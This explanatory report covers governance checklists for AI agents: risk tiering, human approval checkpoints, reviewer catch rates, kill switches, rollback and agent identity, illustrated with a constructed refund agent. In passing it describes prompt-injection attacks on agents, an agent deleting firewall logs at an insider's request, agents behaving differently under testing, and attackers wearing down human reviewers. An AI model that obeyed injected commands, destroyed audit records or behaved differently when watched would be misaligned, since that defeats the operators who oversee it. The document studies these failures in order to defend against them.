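# Governance checklists for autonomous AI systems: identity, kill switches, rollback and the evidence that they work

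## What these checklists are and what they ask for

A governance checklist for autonomous AI systems is a list of controls that an organisation confirms before letting an AI agent act on real systems or giving it more freedom. Such lists cover who answers for the agent, what it may do, under which identity it acts, and how people stop it and undo what it has done. In 2026, government bodies in Singapore and Australia and a group of cyber-security agencies from five countries published long guidance documents on these questions. Professional associations and companies have added lists and case studies.

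### Agents, action-space, autonomy and control

An AI agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over several steps, planning and taking actions through tools. A tool is a connection to other software, such as a function that looks up an order or makes a payment. In most current agents, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses each step based on the instructions and the results so far.

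There is no agreed definition more precise than that. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agentic AI by its common features, which are some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a goal set by a user. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of how eleven frameworks define agentic AI, argues that each definition rests on a technical error or misunderstanding, and that anthropomorphism and a mistaken notion of "levels of autonomy" recur. An organisation can decide whether it needs these controls without resolving the dispute, because the answer depends on which tools its system can call and with what permissions, which it can look up.

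When a system only produces text, a person can catch its mistakes before they take effect. If a chatbot drafts a wrong decision on a refund, an employee can discard the draft, whereas an agent with access to the payment system pays the money. IMDA lists five kinds of harm that follow from this ability to act: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Speed makes these harms worse, because agents can act faster than any overseer can check. Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next. In IMDA's supply chain example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps rely on it and order the wrong amount of stock.

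Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in the material a language model is working on. This is possible because the model takes in its instructions and that material as one stream of text. In a plain chatbot the result is a bad answer, but an agent can carry out the commands. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six cyber-security agencies, describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

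An agent's action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent. If the agent can search and read any file while it diagnoses a fault, but cannot change anything, it has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy. If it can browse the web and modify files, but only after a person approves each step, it has a large action-space and little autonomy. If it browses, writes code, runs tests and releases new features on its own, it has plenty of both. The distinction is useful because an organisation adjusts action-space by adding or removing tools and permissions, and autonomy by changing the agent's instructions and the points at which people step in.

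A control is a technical or organisational measure that limits, records, stops or reverses what the agent does. IMDA uses the word more narrowly, for access controls, human approvals and "guardrails" (software that watches and constrains the agent's behaviour), and treats logging as a separate component. It also separates controls in the surrounding software from controls in the agent's instructions. A checklist item such as "the agent cannot delete customer records" might get a tick with either kind of control, but the tick gives more assurance if the organisation has removed the agent's delete function than if it has only written "never delete records" into the instructions, which the model might not follow. IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding software for higher-risk actions, and its case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, includes a warning that a model may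 "forget" a safeguard that exists only in its instructions.

### Checklist, standard, certificate, law

A readiness checklist records an organisation's own answers, and nobody outside has to review them. A standard sets out requirements that anyone can measure a system against, and usually separates them from recommendations. A certificate is an outside body's statement that it has checked a product or organisation against a standard. A law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce.

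The wording can be nearly the same in all four, so a reader has to check a document's status as well as its text. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has three layers. Statements describe what needs doing. Each statement has criteria, which are either "required" or "recommended", and each criterion has explanatory notes. An agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard. The notes are optional unless the text specifies otherwise, and the Digital Transformation Agency does not intend them as a comprehensive checklist, although a project team could easily use them as one.

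### The main public documents

In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal, Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI published an early list, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The seven practices it proposes include human approval for some actions, a way to trace each agent to a responsible person, and the ability to switch an agent off.

Singapore's framework is the broadest of the 2026 documents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version. It addresses organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them, and it has four dimensions:

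- assess and bound the risks upfront, by choosing suitable uses and limiting the agent's tools, permissions and reach
- make humans meaningfully accountable, by dividing responsibility inside and outside the organisation and by designing approvals that people take seriously
- implement technical controls and processes, from design through testing to gradual release and monitoring
- enable end-user responsibility, by telling users what the agent can do and training those who work with it

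The framework has no legal force of its own. It usually says that organisations "should consider" a measure, and IMDA leaves each organisation to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The OpenClaw case study illustrates how the four dimensions become items that can be checked: keeping the agent off devices that hold sensitive data, giving it its own identity and credentials, attempting forbidden actions before release to see whether the restrictions hold, and logging everything it does.

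*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, also from 2026, is a security document for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Six agencies wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency of the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Each group of recommendations is marked as mainly for developers, vendors or operators. A disclaimer states that the material is general and not legal advice.

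The six agencies sort the dangers into five groups. Privilege risks arise when an agent holds more access than its task needs. Design and configuration risks include permissions that the system checks only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended or obeys the wrong person. In one scenario, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Structural risks come from many connected parts failing together. Accountability risks come from chains of decisions so long and opaque that nobody can tell which part went wrong.

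Appendix A of the same document comes closest to a checklist in form. It lists 18 prerequisites for introducing agents, ten for design and eight for development. Most are ordinary cyber security, such as strong authentication, least privilege (only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it), credentials that expire when the job ends, and threat modelling. None concerns stopping an agent or reversing its actions. The closest is planning and regularly testing the response to incidents. An organisation that used the appendix as its readiness list would miss measures that the agencies recommend a few pages earlier.

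The third document is the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced on 4 June. The agency advises the Australian Government on digital investment. The addendum adds eight statements to the 2025 standard, covering governance and human accountability (AGT.1), the agent's memory (AGT.2), workflow design (AGT.3), data flows between agents (AGT.4), the choice of agent and model (AGT.5), evaluation (AGT.6), tools and protocols (AGT.7) and monitoring (AGT.8). It handles decommissioning by extending Statement 41 of the 2025 standard.

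The addendum's criteria are listed under "Agencies must" or "Agencies should", which sounds more like law than the wording of the other two documents. But the agency describes the addendum as best-practice guidance and expects government bodies to apply it together with the base standard. IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reported that the agency "encouraged" government bodies to begin applying the base standard. The "must" is therefore best read as a condition for meeting the standard.

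A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent by which an authorised person or system halts it. Rollback means returning the agent's configuration, or the systems it changed, to an earlier known state. The addendum's overview places both under decommissioning, but the decommissioning criterion covers only the retirement of an agent: shutting down its processes securely, dealing with its data and memory, and removing or reusing its tools and logs. The Digital Transformation Agency addresses kill switches and rollback mainly in the design statement, under Criterion AGT.3.4. That criterion lists fail-safes under "must", and the list below it includes automatic rollbacks and "setting minimum technical requirements for implementing kill switches".

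The addendum does not state those minimum requirements, so each government body has to write its own. It is also unclear how binding the list is. If the base standard's rule on explanatory notes carries over, a system needs some kind of fail-safe to meet the standard, and a kill switch is one suggested way to provide it.

### What the three documents cover

The table compares the three documents on ten subjects. "Explicit" means the document names the control, "implied" means a reader could derive it from something close by, and "absent" means neither applies.

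| Subject | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate | Digital Transformation Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Explicit: duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Explicit: risk ownership and legal accountability in policy | Explicit: a human accountable for agents' decisions (AGT.1.1) |
| Risk assessment | Explicit: factors for impact and for likelihood | Explicit: threat modelling; impact, likelihood and reversibility of each action | Implied: left to the base standard |
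| Identity and access | Explicit: unique identity, least privilege | Explicit: own keys or certificates, trusted registry, least privilege | Explicit: unique identity and restricted access (AGT.3.3) |
| Human approval | Explicit: checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Explicit: approval before high-impact actions | Explicit: intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions (AGT.1.2) |
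| Logging and monitoring | Explicit: alert thresholds, protected logs | Explicit: monitoring of all operations, no write access to logs | Explicit: monitoring under "must" (AGT.8.1), audit logging of tools under "should" (AGT.7.1) |
| Stopping | Explicit, in general terms: taking agents offline, halting, termination | Explicit in the main text: interruption during a task; absent from Appendix A | Explicit: kill switches (AGT.3.4) |
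| Rollback | Implied: reversibility as a risk factor, version control | Explicit in the main text: return to known-good behaviour; absent from Appendix A | Explicit: automatic rollbacks (AGT.3.4), earlier versions of prompts (AGT.5.3) |
| Testing | Explicit: whole workflows, repeated runs, realistic settings | Explicit: adversarial tests, sandboxes, incident response | Explicit: agents, tools, environment and memory (AGT.6) |
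| Suppliers | Explicit: contracts, disclosure, security features | Explicit: trusted sources, registry of components | Explicit, briefly: accountability towards third parties (AGT.1.1) |
| Decommissioning | Implied: removal of identities no longer in use | Absent | Explicit: processes, memory, tools and logs (Criterion 147) |

The three documents agree on most of what should happen before an agent acts. They all call for each agent to have its own identity, with access limited to what the task needs. They also call for people to be able to step in before an action that is risky or hard to reverse, and for a record from which events can be reconstructed. IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate both recommend staged release, in which an organisation gradually widens an agent's users, tasks or autonomy as evidence accumulates. The Digital Transformation Agency sets a different condition.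 Government bodies must not go beyond early design or experiment until they have confirmed that their data are good and secure enough for the level of autonomy.

Agreement among the three documents is weak evidence that a control works, because they draw on the same body of security practice. IMDA even cites the same security projects as the six agencies do. Least privilege and separate credentials have a long record in conventional computing. The guidance also includes controls specific to agents, such as having one agent monitor another, but gives no results showing how often they succeed.

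The checklists also differ in ways that a tally of ticks would hide. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests meeting the requirement that a system explain its decisions by recording the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out before answering. Singapore's IMDA cautions that this text may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An organisation could therefore satisfy the Australian guidance with a record that IMDA tells reviewers to distrust. On accountability, IMDA would accept an identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, whereas the Australian addendum assigns accountability to a human even when the agents made every decision.

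The checklists differ most on when to use agents at all. The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would work or the task could be dropped. IMDA asks organisations to weigh risk against benefit, and its case studies include agents in payroll, recruitment and private banking, with corresponding controls or human reviewers.

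The three documents cover stopping an agent in much less detail than access. IMDA recommends mechanisms to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and mentions termination and fallback solutions for catastrophic cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people be able to interrupt a task while it runs, and that agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. None of the documents sets a time limit for stopping an agent. They also give little guidance on unfinished work, and a stopped agent may leave a customer with a cancelled order and no refund. The goal should be a safe state, in which the stopped agent and its unfinished work do no further harm.

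The guidance on rollback is thin in a different way. The clearest recommendation, from the cyber agencies, is to keep versions of a system so that operators can return it to behaviour known to be good. This repairs the agent but does not undo the payments and emails that the faulty version has already sent. For those, an organisation needs compensating actions, such as reclaiming a payment, to offset what it cannot erase. The agencies mention "reversibility following task execution" as a design goal but do not describe how to achieve it. Information Age reported that the 2025 Australian standard had already advised government bodies to support their AI systems with continuity plans and rollback.

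Decommissioning is the least developed subject outside Australia. Singapore's framework covers only the removal of identities that are no longer needed. The cyber agencies recommend comparing the registry of agents with the agents actually running. This would find a forgotten agent, but the recommendation doesn't cover what to do with its memory, its stored data and its credentials in other companies' systems.

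### Checklists from associations and vendors

*Governance in the age of agentic AI* (2026) is a sponsored white paper for business leaders, published by the Governance Institute of Australia, an association of governance and risk professionals. It has chapters on law, ethics and the role of the board, and its appendix is an "Agentic AI readiness checklist". The appendix is literally a checklist, which makes it easier to take into a meeting than a 50-page framework.

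Companies that sell agents, or software to control them, describe their own measures in similar terms. IMDA's framework includes about a dozen company case studies, and several contain the sort of precise figure that tends to end up in a checklist. Dayos, which sells workflow automation software, lets an agent close simple IT tickets without an engineer and has a reviewer audit a sample biweekly. Dayos justifies this by saying that every such action is reversible, which explains why an audit after the event may be enough but not why it is biweekly. Cyber Sierra, which automates answers to security questionnaires, ends an agent's run if the output fails its checks three times, but does not explain why it chose that number.

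Terminal 3, a data privacy company, does better with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum transfer equal to the total base salary plus a margin. A reviewer can see that most of the limit comes from salaries and can ask about the margin.

A time limit for stopping an agent has to be derived in the same way. Suppose a checklist requires that staff be able to disable an agent within 60 seconds. In that time, an agent that completes one transaction a minute will complete about one more, while an agent that completes 50 a second will complete 3,000. The limit may be generous for the first agent and useless for the second. To judge it, an organisation has to multiply the delay by the agent's rate and by the harm a bad action would cause. None of the three government documents supports 60 seconds, or any other figure, as a general limit.

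The vendor accounts call for caution for two more reasons. First, the controls are often the vendor's own product. Terminal 3, for example, enforces its payroll limits inside its own secure hardware environment and records them on its own ledger. Second, the reported results are mostly savings. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra reports cutting a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither account includes an error rate or a count of incidents before and after the controls went in. The accounts are useful descriptions of how companies built their controls, but weak evidence that those controls prevented harm.

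### A constructed example: the refund agent

In this constructed example, a retailer runs an agent that handles refund requests. It processes 60 tickets an hour for 20 hours a day, or 1,200 a day. For each ticket, it reads the customer's message and the order, decides whether to pay a refund, issues any payment, and emails the customer. Refunds average $40. If they stay near that average, the agent can pay out at most about $2,400 an hour and $48,000 a day in ordinary operation, even if it refunds every ticket.

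The constructed agent has a small action-space of three tools, which read orders, issue refunds and send emails. It has more autonomy than this suggests, because it judges each customer's story itself and chooses the refund amount and the wording of the reply. It cannot alter the order records, but it can pay out money and write to people outside the company. IMDA lists both payments and outgoing communications among the irreversible actions that may need human approval.

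Its inputs are also a weakness, because anyone who can write to customer service can send the model text that looks like instructions from the retailer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related failure in a system that sorts support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling component from another supplier, which nobody had reviewed properly. The ticket agent keeps relying on permissions it obtained at start-up, and the attacker moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

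The retailer's agent may not pass the cyber agencies' first test, which is that the task be low-risk and non-sensitive. A single $40 refund is surely low-risk, but it is harder to describe 1,200 decisions a day that way when each has a customer's name and order history attached. The retailer would have to settle this before starting on the rest of the list.

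## Deciding what the agent may do alone and what needs approval

An organisation can take six steps to decide how much freedom to give an agent. It lists the agent's possible actions, scores the risk of each, assigns each action to a tier, names an accountable owner, sets the points at which a person must approve, and then accepts or refuses the remaining risk. IMDA's framework and the guidance from the six cyber agencies together cover these steps, but neither presents them as one sequence.

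### Listing and scoring the actions

The list should contain actions rather than tools, because one tool can permit both minor and serious actions. The constructed refund agent could use its single refund tool to return $40 to the card that paid, or to send a much larger sum to a card the retailer has never seen. The list should also include combinations of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval requests, points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, two refunds that each follow the rules are wrong together if both are for the same broken kettle.

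IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and names five factors for each. Impact depends on how much error the field of use tolerates, whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can reach external systems, how wide its range of actions is, and whether the organisation can reverse them. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to external systems, whether another company supplies or runs the agent, and how complex the whole system is. External systems appear in both lists because the agent can leak data to them and receive prompt injections from them.

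Reversibility deserves the most attention because it determines whether the organisation can tolerate discovering a mistake late. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily be moved, with one that emails people outside the organisation. An action may also be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, such as entering into a contract. The reversal has to come in time, too. A retailer that notices a wrong refund the same evening is more likely to recover the money than one that notices at the end of the quarter.

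The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat reversibility as a separate factor, whereas IMDA counts it as part of impact, and this can affect which actions need approval. If an organisation multiplies impact by likelihood, an irreversible action that rarely goes wrong can get a middling score. If it scores reversibility separately, it can require approval for every high-impact action it cannot undo. Neither document provides a scale or weights, so two organisations could follow the same guidance and score the same agent differently.

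For the constructed refund agent, the scoring might come out as follows.

| Action | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood | Reversible? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's order | Low, unless details reach someone else | Low | Yes, but a leak is not | Alone |
| Refund about $40 to the card that paid | Low for one ticket | Moderate, as the agent judges the story | Partly | Alone |
| Refund an unusually large sum, or a customer with many earlier claims | Moderate | Higher | Partly | Approval |
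| Email the customer the decision | Low | Low | No | Alone |
| Email an offer that goes beyond the refund | Moderate, as it may bind the retailer | Moderate | No | Approval |
| Refund to a card that did not pay | High | High under attack | Rarely | Never |

Scores for single actions don't account for repetition. A wrong $40 refund is trivial, but if the hypothetical agent makes the same mistake on every ticket, it pays out about $2,400 an hour. The retailer should score the second row twice, once for an isolated mistake and once for one that repeats until somebody notices.

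### Sorting the actions into tiers

The most detailed example of tiering in IMDA's framework comes from Dayos, the workflow automation company, which replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The agent reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before release, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores placed each type in one of three tiers:

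- Tier 1 holds 60% of tickets, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries. Dayos rates them as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket is closed. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer later audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores.
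- Tier 2 holds 30%, such as updates to the chart of accounts and failed connections between systems. These are moderately severe and partly reversible. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix. A qualified engineer has to sign off before anything happens.
- Tier 3 holds 10%, such as releases of new software, security changes and changes to permissions. These are severe and hard to reverse, and the agent does not touch them. Dayos intends to reconsider specific actions in this tier as safeguards improve.

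This is Dayos's own account, and it gives no error rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent makes fewer mistakes on password resets than on connection faults, or whether engineers ever reject its fixes. The percentages are shares of tickets and don't measure how much risk each share carries.

The tiers also overlap. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes in Tier 3, but granting access usually means changing a permission. "Fully reversible" is also an overstatement, because an administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the recipient will still know what they read in the meantime. An organisation that copies the scheme should write down which tier such cases belong to.

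MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses tiers to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets before release. It sorts whole agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as the scope of their actions and permissions, the data they use and their human oversight. Low-level agents go through a light process, middle levels through the company's established AI impact assessment, and higher levels through enterprise architecture review, with testing where appropriate. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. Before enabling agents at those levels, it is building software that enforces policy while they run. Agents built into other companies' products stay inside those products by default.

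Dayos's method is for deciding which tickets an agent may close alone, and MSD's is for deciding how closely to review an agent before anyone uses it. An organisation with one agent mainly needs Dayos's method. One with hundreds probably needs both, MSD's because it cannot give every agent a full review, and Dayos's because an agent at a middle level may still have one or two actions that it should never take alone.

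### Naming an accountable owner

When several teams share the duties, as in IMDA's framework, each can easily leave a decision to the others. In the framework's case study from the professional services firm PwC Singapore, an application drafts sections of internal reports. One role, the "use case owner", confirms that the application's purpose is legitimate and suitable, and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

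The owner needs the authority to narrow the agent's task or withdraw the agent. In the constructed example, the owner could be the retailer's head of customer service. It should not be the employee who approves refunds during a shift, because that employee has two minutes per ticket and no say in which tickets arrive. The cyber agencies also recommend clearly assigning responsibility for errors. If a vendor supplies the agent, IMDA advises settling obligations on security, performance and data protection in the contract, and reassessing the deployment if gaps remain.

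### Whether to allow higher-risk tasks at all

The owner also has to decide whether the task suits an agent. The cyber agencies limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but IMDA is willing to accept riskier ones if the controls match the risk.

The agencies' main reason is that nobody can yet verify an agent's behaviour well enough. Standards and security tools for agents are immature, and governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents. Evaluations only partly reproduce real conditions, and small changes in wording can alter their results. Agents may also behave differently during testing. The agencies conclude that organisations should expect unexpected behaviour and, until methods mature, prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

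IMDA shares some of this caution. It accepts that fixed, rule-based workflows serve some tasks better, and it advises against using OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. But it expects limits on tools, permissions and autonomy to reduce the risk of many other uses to a tolerable level. At Bank of Singapore, for instance, agents read a customer's tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on the source of the customer's wealth. Staff review the drafts and make every decision. This task would still fail the cyber agencies' test, simply because the data is sensitive.

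The agencies' rule limits agents to low-risk work, but their document also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, which such agents should seldom attempt. The agencies most likely want a second barrier, since they describe oversight partly as a way to keep agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones.

Much of the dispute is about how far an organisation can trust its controls to reduce a risk it has recognised. Several of IMDA's higher-risk case studies rely on a person reviewing the agent's work, so which advice to follow depends partly on the evidence of how well people do this.

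### Setting the approval checkpoints

An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must wait for a person's decision. IMDA suggests checkpoints before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and at points that users choose, such as purchases above a certain amount. The cyber agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide where the checkpoints go. An agent may still stop and ask when it is uncertain, as long as it cannot remove a checkpoint that people have set.

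IMDA's list, applied literally, would require a person to approve every ticket in the constructed example, because every ticket ends in an email and many include a payment. Reviewing 1,200 tickets a day at two minutes each would take 40 staff hours. The agent handles 60 tickets an hour, so two people would have to review without a break for as long as it runs. Requiring approval for only the riskiest 10%, or 120 tickets, would take four staff hours a day.

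The retailer can use fixed rules to select the 120, based on refund size, the number of earlier claims, conflicts with delivery records and message text that resembles instructions. It should test the rules on past tickets, because a threshold that flags 10% of cases in March may flag 25% after Christmas. Choosing a threshold to fit four hours of staff time is understandable, but the owner should record that the budget determined the level of risk accepted.

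The form of approval can depend on the action. IMDA considers a simple approve-or-reject choice enough for simple actions. For a complex plan, it may be better to let the person edit the plan, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require a written reason. Amazon Web Services offers a similar choice in Bedrock Agents, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). One setting asks the user to confirm an action, and the other hands control back so the user can change the details or add context.

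In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, how long an approval lasts depends on the action. The agent can read files without approval. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the system can require approval again. IMDA also advises denying an action by default when the approver is unreachable. The hypothetical retailer would need this rule for its agent, which works 20 hours a day.

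### How often people catch a bad action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's software-writing agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. The high approval rate alone is little evidence that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

The same announcement describes an experiment that gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

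Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the set-up may have favoured the check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer who was. The announcement also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

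People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged each action separately let through about 40% of these overreaching actions. An automated reviewer let through about 46%, so it did not show the large advantage Anthropic measured.

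The two experiments probably differ so much because bad actions were far more common in Yan's. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Most organisations would be closer to the second case, because an agent that got a third of its actions wrong would soon be withdrawn.

### Why approval fails

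One cause is the number of prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved all actions in advance.

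Experienced users interrupt Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this interpretation. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Stepping in also works better for code, which a developer can restore, than for a payment or an email.

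Anthropic's wider data show how unusual the hypothetical refund agent's position is. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does 1,200 times a day.

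A second cause is automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. It followed 400 people reviewing code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Over the same months, approval of code written by people in the same projects did not rise.

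Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern best, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and all four agents they compared were updated during 2025. If the code improved, some of the extra approval was justified. The change is also modest. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later paper using the same collection of reviews, reports it as a quarter of a standard deviation.

The third cause is poor information. In 31 of the file-handling cases, the prompt did not tell the user what the action would do. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's accuracy and safety and foreseeing the consequences. It adds that people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see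 it before forming their own. The Singapore Consensus cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers deliberately tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

### Making approval more reliable

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and stating the risk clearly, without long logs. Tencent's agent explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests make consequences and reversibility clearer, and that users be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. These practices address a real weakness, but none of the sources measures whether they help reviewers catch more errors.

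Reviewing plans may be a better use of people's attention than approving each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that they engage with plans, though many rejections may reflect taste rather than safety concerns.

Standing rules reduced the number of approval requests but did not improve protection when Yan tested them. Some participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the resulting requests. An organisation can avoid this by deciding more cases in advance. In the constructed example, the rule "never refund a card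 that did not pay" blocks such refunds without asking a reviewer to approve them.

The strongest result favours automated review, but it comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in such review. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It opposes rules that would require approval for every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily improving safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

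IMDA suggests checking whether approval still works by tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long they take. A low override rate or a short response time may indicate rubber-stamping. But reviewers will also rarely override an excellent agent, and a long response time doesn't necessarily mean careful review. In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers left fewer comments while the median time before they responded rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions waited longer in a queue. An organisation should therefore measure response time from when the reviewer opens the request.

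Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates next to later defects, but they did not test any of these measures. A more direct method, borrowed from the design of Anthropic's experiment, is to occasionally insert a fake request that the reviewer should refuse. The share refused is a catch rate, which measures how often reviewers stop bad requests. An override rate doesn't measure this. For the hypothetical retailer, planting one false claim in every 50 reviewed tickets would add two or three tickets a day, or about five minutes of work.

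### Accepting or refusing the remaining risk

To judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, the owner needs numbers, even rough ones.

Suppose the hypothetical refund agent gets 2% of its 1,200 daily tickets wrong, or 24 a day, and half of those errors fall in the riskiest 10% of tickets. Suppose also that the retailer's reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, who caught 17% of errors in their first 50 requests and 5% after that. If five people split all 1,200 tickets, each reviews 240, and together they catch 7.5% of the errors, or about two of the 24. If three people split only the 120 riskiest tickets, each reviews 40, and together they catch 17% of 12 errors, which is also about two. Reviewing every ticket therefore takes ten times as much reviewer time to catch about the same number of errors.

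The assumed catch rates come from coding, and trained refund staff might do far better. If they caught 60% of errors, as Yan's participants did, full review would stop about 14 errors and review of the riskiest tenth would stop about seven. Full review would then be worth considering, but it would still take 36 more staff hours a day to catch seven more errors, which total $280 at $40 each.

Across these cases, 10 to 22 errors a day get through. If all of them are unjustified $40 refunds, the retailer loses roughly $400 to $900 a day, which it can compare with the staff time saved. The larger risk is a fault or an attack that affects every ticket. With 1,080 tickets going through unreviewed each day, the agent could pay out about $43,200 in a day. The retailer would need a spending limit that the payment system enforces and a fast way to stop the agent, since more approvals are a poor defence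 against this kind of failure.

The owner should record the decision with the assumed error rate, the measured catch rate, the largest plausible loss and the changes that would require a new decision, such as a new tool or a higher average refund. If the loss is too high, the owner can narrow the agent's task. The agent could draft each refund for an employee to issue, but that brings back the 40 hours of review. In that case, a fixed rule that automatically pays small claims with a matching order may serve the retailer better than an agent.

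## Giving the agent an identity and limiting its access

Once the owner has accepted the remaining risk, the organisation's other systems have to enforce the limits the owner set. In the constructed example, the payment system has to verify that a request comes from the retailer's refund agent and check how much that agent may pay, and to whom. If the agent has no identity of its own, the payment system cannot apply a limit to it, and nobody can later work out which program paid.

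### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication checks that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. A person might use a password, while a program uses a credential, often a secret cryptographic key. The program signs a message with the key, and the other system can verify the signature without seeing the key.

Authorisation is the decision about what an authenticated person or program may do. A shop assistant who enters the right PIN at a till has been authenticated, but may not be authorised to refund $500.

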